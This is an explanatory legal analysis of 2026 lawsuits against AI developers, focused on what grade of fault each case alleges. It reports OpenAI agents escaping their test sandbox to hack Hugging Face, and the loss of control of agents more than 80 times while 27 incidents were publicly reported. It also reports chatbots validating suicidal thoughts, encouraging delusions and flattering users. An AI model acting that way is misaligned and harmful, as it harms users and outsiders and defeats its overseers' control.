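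KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, which led Anthropic to review its own records. If OpenAI had not, Anthropic might have kept testing on machines connected to the internet, and could more plausibly have called the next intrusion a surprise.

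### The hacking suits

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that his company was not taking legal action then. On 29 September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes to be accessed" one. This wording suits the case better than the CFAA's because a company can cause access without doing the hacking itself. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in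 willful blindness". The best evidence for this claim is the warnings from May and June. They would support wilful blindness only if somebody strongly suspected that the agents were hacking outsiders and chose not to look, whereas failing to pass on a warning is more like negligence.

LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it also has to show that the break-in injured LASST itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. This argument has some precedent. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

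LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would, among other things, forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Read literally, this would do little to prevent another accidental escape, because OpenAI would not be acting knowingly. LASST also asks the court to ban unfair business practices, which could cover careless testing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case appears to be pending, with no reported ruling.

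On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). Florida had already cited the break-in in its own case against the company. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a description that fits negligence (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That would be closer to recklessness if he can prove it.

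The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state seeks an injunction, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so an injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI.

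OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It may also hurt the company, which can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable if every major lab has identified the problem. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK reported on them in mid-November.

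## What lawsuits have alleged and courts have decided

California's case is one of dozens in which people or governments accuse an AI developer of being at fault. Courts have not yet made findings in most of them. Plaintiffs can allege negligence, recklessness and intent in the same complaint, and prove whichever they can. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the accusations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiff still has not proved anything about what the company knew.

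Courts apply the middle grades of fault to companies, mainly to decide whether to award punitive damages. The clearest recent example is a case about a car.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

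In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he had looked away and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and did too little to check that they were watching the road. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

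In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn drivers. The jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

The design and warning claims required no proof of fault, but the punitive damages did. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct "so reckless or wanting in care" that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives and safety. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because she thought reasonable jurors could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life. In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has said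 it will appeal.

The jury thought the driver was twice as much to blame as Tesla but still found Tesla's conduct bad enough to punish. A chatbot developer can't assume it will escape punishment by showing that the user behaved worse. But the plaintiffs had evidence that most people suing chatbot developers lack. Tesla's own instructions limited where drivers should use Autopilot, and a government agency had warned that the car didn't enforce that limit.

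### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants argued, among other things, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

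In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including the claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida requires intentional or reckless conduct.

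Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was ruling only on whether the complaint could go ahead, so a defence lawyer's article on Mondaq fairly describes the question of whether the app was a product as still open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the company was careless.

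*Raine v. OpenAI* is further from a decision. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and product liability, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most harmful thoughts. *Time* reported that their lawyers changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct when they amended the complaint in October. They now alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide. Earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss it, and later ones required it to keep the conversation going.

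"Intentional" could mislead here, because the family accuses OpenAI of intending to loosen its rules, not of intending anyone to die. On the legal scale, a company that deliberately removes a safeguard and ignores the danger is reckless, unless somebody was practically certain that users would die. The family's lead lawyer has said he expects to prove that OpenAI fully knew its changes would lead to deaths, which would count as knowledge but still not purpose. In California, the distinction may matter little for punitive damages, because conscious disregard is enough.

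OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that if anything could be called the cause, it was Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It also said that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times.

Raine did not misuse ChatGPT in the sense writers on AI risk usually mean. OpenAI is relying on an older defence from product liability, under which a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from a use it couldn't reasonably foresee. This defence works less well for a chatbot company than for a lawnmower manufacturer whose customer used the mower to trim a hedge, because teenagers predictably tell chatbots about their troubles, even if the terms of use forbid it.

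The lawyers on Mondaq think such cases will depend on causation. They expect defendants to point to earlier mental illness and other pressures in the user's life, and to demand proof that a particular feature of the chatbot caused the death. When they wrote in early 2026, the court in *Raine* had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. No verdict has been reported since.

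Three suits filed in San Francisco in October 2026 make more serious accusations, including negligence, manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). One alleges that ChatGPT brought up death with Mathias Habib, a healthy 15-year-old, and convinced him that it was freedom. In the other two, the plaintiffs say that months of conversation with the chatbot made them psychotic. A civil court can't convict anyone of manslaughter, so the lawyers presumably hope to show that OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people like their clients. Deliberate encouragement will be very hard to prove unless a court attributes the chatbot's apparent purposes to the company. By December, San Francisco's courts were handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against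 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account because of conversations about gun violence. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* reports that some of OpenAI's safety staff urged the company to alert the authorities and that the company chose not to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

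Victims and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco that spring for negligence, product liability and other wrongs. One plaintiff, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived catastrophic gunshot wounds. Her lawyers say the ban meant very little because OpenAI's help page told banned users how to register again immediately with a different email address. They also say OpenAI acted with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", and list earlier attacks in Las Vegas, Finland and Florida.

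Knowing what other users had done isn't the same in law as knowing that this user would kill, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have been practically certain that she would. Recklessness fits much better, because people at the company had read her conversations, some of them thought the danger serious enough to involve the police, and somebody decided against it. Few of the other complaints describe a decision about one identified danger.

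The Gebala suit nevertheless calls this decision negligent, probably because negligence is enough for compensation. A lawyer who alleges more than negligence has more to prove and gains mainly a chance of punitive damages. A complaint can therefore name a lower grade of fault than the alleged facts would support.

The suit also compares OpenAI with Ford, which sold the Pinto in the 1970s with a fuel tank that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Gebala's lawyers repeat the story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay settlements than to fix the car, although the law professor Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that much of this story was a myth. The Pinto cases still show that recklessness is not a new idea in cases against manufacturers, and that prosecutors have found it harder to prove than injured people have. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million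 in punitive damages for a badly burned boy, holding that conscious disregard of other people's safety was enough. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

Whether OpenAI should have called the police depends partly on how many other accounts looked similar. Suppose it bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and the owner of one later kills eight people. If each life is worth $10 million, the average banned account carries $8,000 of expected harm. If calling the police would prevent the attack half the time, each call averts $4,000 of harm on average. Reporting every account isn't worthwhile if each call costs $2,000 in staff and police time and visits to innocent people do another $5,000 of harm on average. But if reviewers can pick out the 1,000 most worrying accounts, and the killer is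 always among them, each call averts $40,000 and is easily worth making. A jury would therefore want to know how often the staff who urged OpenAI to report this account made such requests.

The plaintiffs also need to establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn anybody. They rely on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. They argue that ChatGPT took on the same duty by practising therapy without a licence. Even if a chatbot can be a therapist, the comparison has an obvious weakness, because *Tarasoff* involved a threat to one identifiable woman. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* summarises a later Mother Jones article, which reported that the banned account had discussed attacking a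 well-known shopping mall. Nobody could have worked out from this which school to protect, although the police might still have visited the shooter.

OpenAI says it has a zero-tolerance policy on violence and has strengthened its safeguards. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In court the company has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve that province's police, mental health services and gun laws (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Where the cases are heard could matter as much as the degree of fault, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and award punitive damages sparingly.

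After mediation failed, witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits in September. British Columbia's premier said OpenAI had withdrawn from the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The provincial government is now also suing, alleging negligence.

In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI's records of the conversations to be made public with narrow redactions, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The records are due to be released on 8 December. Corley wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a struggling minor were a central issue. She has not decided whether those responses, or OpenAI's silence, were negligent.

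### Florida's accusation of gross negligence

The victims of the Florida State University shooting are suing as well. OpenAI linked an account to the gunman only after the attack, so its staff apparently made no decision about him beforehand. The widow of one victim accuses the company of bad design rather than of ignoring a known danger. She argues that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat. In November, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

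Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a broader case against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The ten counts in Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) include strict liability, negligence, gross negligence and fraud. In the gross negligence count, Uthmeier alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger and acted in "reckless disregard" of it. That wording covers negligence as well as recklessness. Uthmeier also uses Florida's definition of gross negligence for punitive damages, so his lawyers would eventually have to prove something close to what the jury found against Tesla.

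His most specific evidence concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. He alleges that OpenAI learned of Google's plans for a competing model, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and replaced months of safety testing with one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them himself. If this is true, a senior officer knew that a particular release lacked a particular precaution, and competition with Google wouldn't excuse his decision. That knowledge is much better evidence of recklessness than a speech about the dangers of AI.

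However, much of this comes from press reports and former employees, and no court has tested it. Florida would also have to show that longer testing would have prevented the harm. Uthmeier mentions OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too flattering, but that admission was about an update in April 2025, nearly a year after the hurried tests, so even thorough testing in 2024 could not have found the fault.

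The word "willful" in the complaint can also cover negligence. Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company can commit one without realising that it is treating customers unfairly or deceiving them, as long as it ought to have realised.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon was to hear it (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The company argued that the case raised federal questions because Uthmeier had cited a federal law on children's privacy. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

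Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation in April, after prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News, he said that if a human had been on the other side of the conversations, "we would be charging them for conspiracy to commit murder". But conspiracy requires an agreement and an intention that somebody commit the crime, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended that. Manslaughter would be a more realistic charge, because Florida defines it to include killing by "culpable negligence", which its courts treat as reckless disregard for human life.

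Prosecutors would still have to connect that state of mind to people at OpenAI and show that the company's conduct caused the deaths. The company denies wrongdoing and told Engadget that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. In September Uthmeier asked for new laws to impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). His request suggests that he isn't confident in the existing laws. No charges have been reported.

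Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of deception, for presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide and violence, or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. A deception claim helps a state because it can focus on what the company told the public, and may not need to establish how careful the company was when it built the model.

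### Injunctions before a disaster

Compensation comes too late for the disasters that worry Krueger, so the plaintiffs in two cases ask courts to stop AI development before one happens.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its risks every time they log in, and stop ChatGPT from referring to itself in the first person. Someone asking for an injunction normally has to show that they will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, but Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing its consumer protection law only has to show that it is substantially likely to win.

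If Florida's attorney general is right, he doesn't have to prove how likely a catastrophe is. But his request to stop development fits his lawsuit poorly. He filed the suit before the Hugging Face break-in, and it is mostly about how OpenAI designed and advertised a chatbot for consumers. A judge could find the advertising misleading without concluding that OpenAI should stop training models in California. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that governments should set safety standards. The judge had not ruled on the request when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and no ruling seems to have followed.

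On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI business) in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. According to Common Dreams, they want the court to stop all five companies from developing and releasing new models. Under such an order, none of the five could gain by rushing while the others waited, but the order wouldn't bind anyone else.

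Negligence would be a poor basis for this suit, because a negligence claim requires an injury and the plaintiffs want to prevent one. They rely instead on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance law lets a city get an injunction against a fireworks factory that stores powder beside a school, even if nothing has exploded. The Unfair Competition Law similarly lets a court restrain a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice.

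The two claims differ in what the plaintiffs must show about the companies' knowledge. The best precedent for the nuisance claim is a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older houses, because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The plaintiffs had to show that the companies actually knew of the hazard, not just that they should have known. The companies didn't need to know which children would be poisoned, so this standard is closer to the awareness required for recklessness than to practical certainty of harm. The other claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, doesn't generally require any guilty state of mind.

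This explains why the nonprofits emphasize what the companies know. CBS News quotes their allegation that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The nonprofits support it with executives' public warnings and incidents in which agents escaped control. If true, the allegation may be enough for a nuisance claim, but it would be weak evidence that a particular release was reckless.

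The plaintiffs' greater difficulty is probability. Lead paint had already poisoned many children, and doctors understood how. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and courts are usually reluctant to issue injunctions against harm that is merely possible. If a judge required the harm to be more likely than not, the plaintiffs would lose even if the chance of human extinction were 40%. A better approach would be the Colorado Supreme Court's in the skiing case, where a smaller probability was enough if the harm was severe. The judge would also have to decide whether the danger was unreasonable by weighing it against the benefits new models might bring to medicine, science and the companies' customers.

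Courts in other states have also resisted using public nuisance this way. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. In California, private plaintiffs, unlike attorneys general, generally have to show that a public nuisance harms them in some special way, and that unfair competition has cost them money or property. Human extinction would harm everybody in the same way, so the nonprofits may have to rely on smaller losses of their own, as LASST does with its staff's time.

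The nonprofits' suit is a few weeks old, and the companies' formal defences have not been reported. The companies will probably argue that legislators, rather than a single judge, should decide whether the country builds more powerful AI. The nonprofits can reply that the defendants' own leaders want something similar, since Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, all supported an industry-wide slowdown in October. But an executive can, without contradiction, want governments to slow every company down and deny that his own is breaking the law.

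### How the cases stand

For each case, the table lists the most serious fault alleged and the case's status in early December 2026. Where the reports do not give a grade of fault, it lists the main claim.

| Case | Fault or claim | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Gross negligence | The driver alone was to blame | Verdict of about $243 million against Tesla, which the trial judge upheld |
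| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Knowledge, in the claim against Google | The output was protected speech | Settled before trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Intentional misconduct, in the lawyers' description | The user's "misuse" caused the harm | Pending |
| San Francisco suits of October 2026 | Deliberate encouragement of suicide | Not reported | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Negligence, with facts that suggest recklessness | The cases belong in British Columbia | Pending |
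| Florida State University suits | Defective design | The law does not recognise the claims | Pending |
| Florida's civil suit | Fraud and gross negligence | OpenAI paused training, and wants industry-wide rules | Pending, with no reported ruling on the injunction |
| Florida's criminal investigation | None yet | OpenAI denies wrongdoing | No reported charges |
| Eight states' suits | Deception about safety | OpenAI protects younger users | Pending |
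| Four nonprofits' suit | Knowledge of a catastrophic risk | Not reported | Pending |

Only the Tesla case has reached a verdict. In the cases against chatbot developers, no judge or jury has found the company negligent, let alone reckless.
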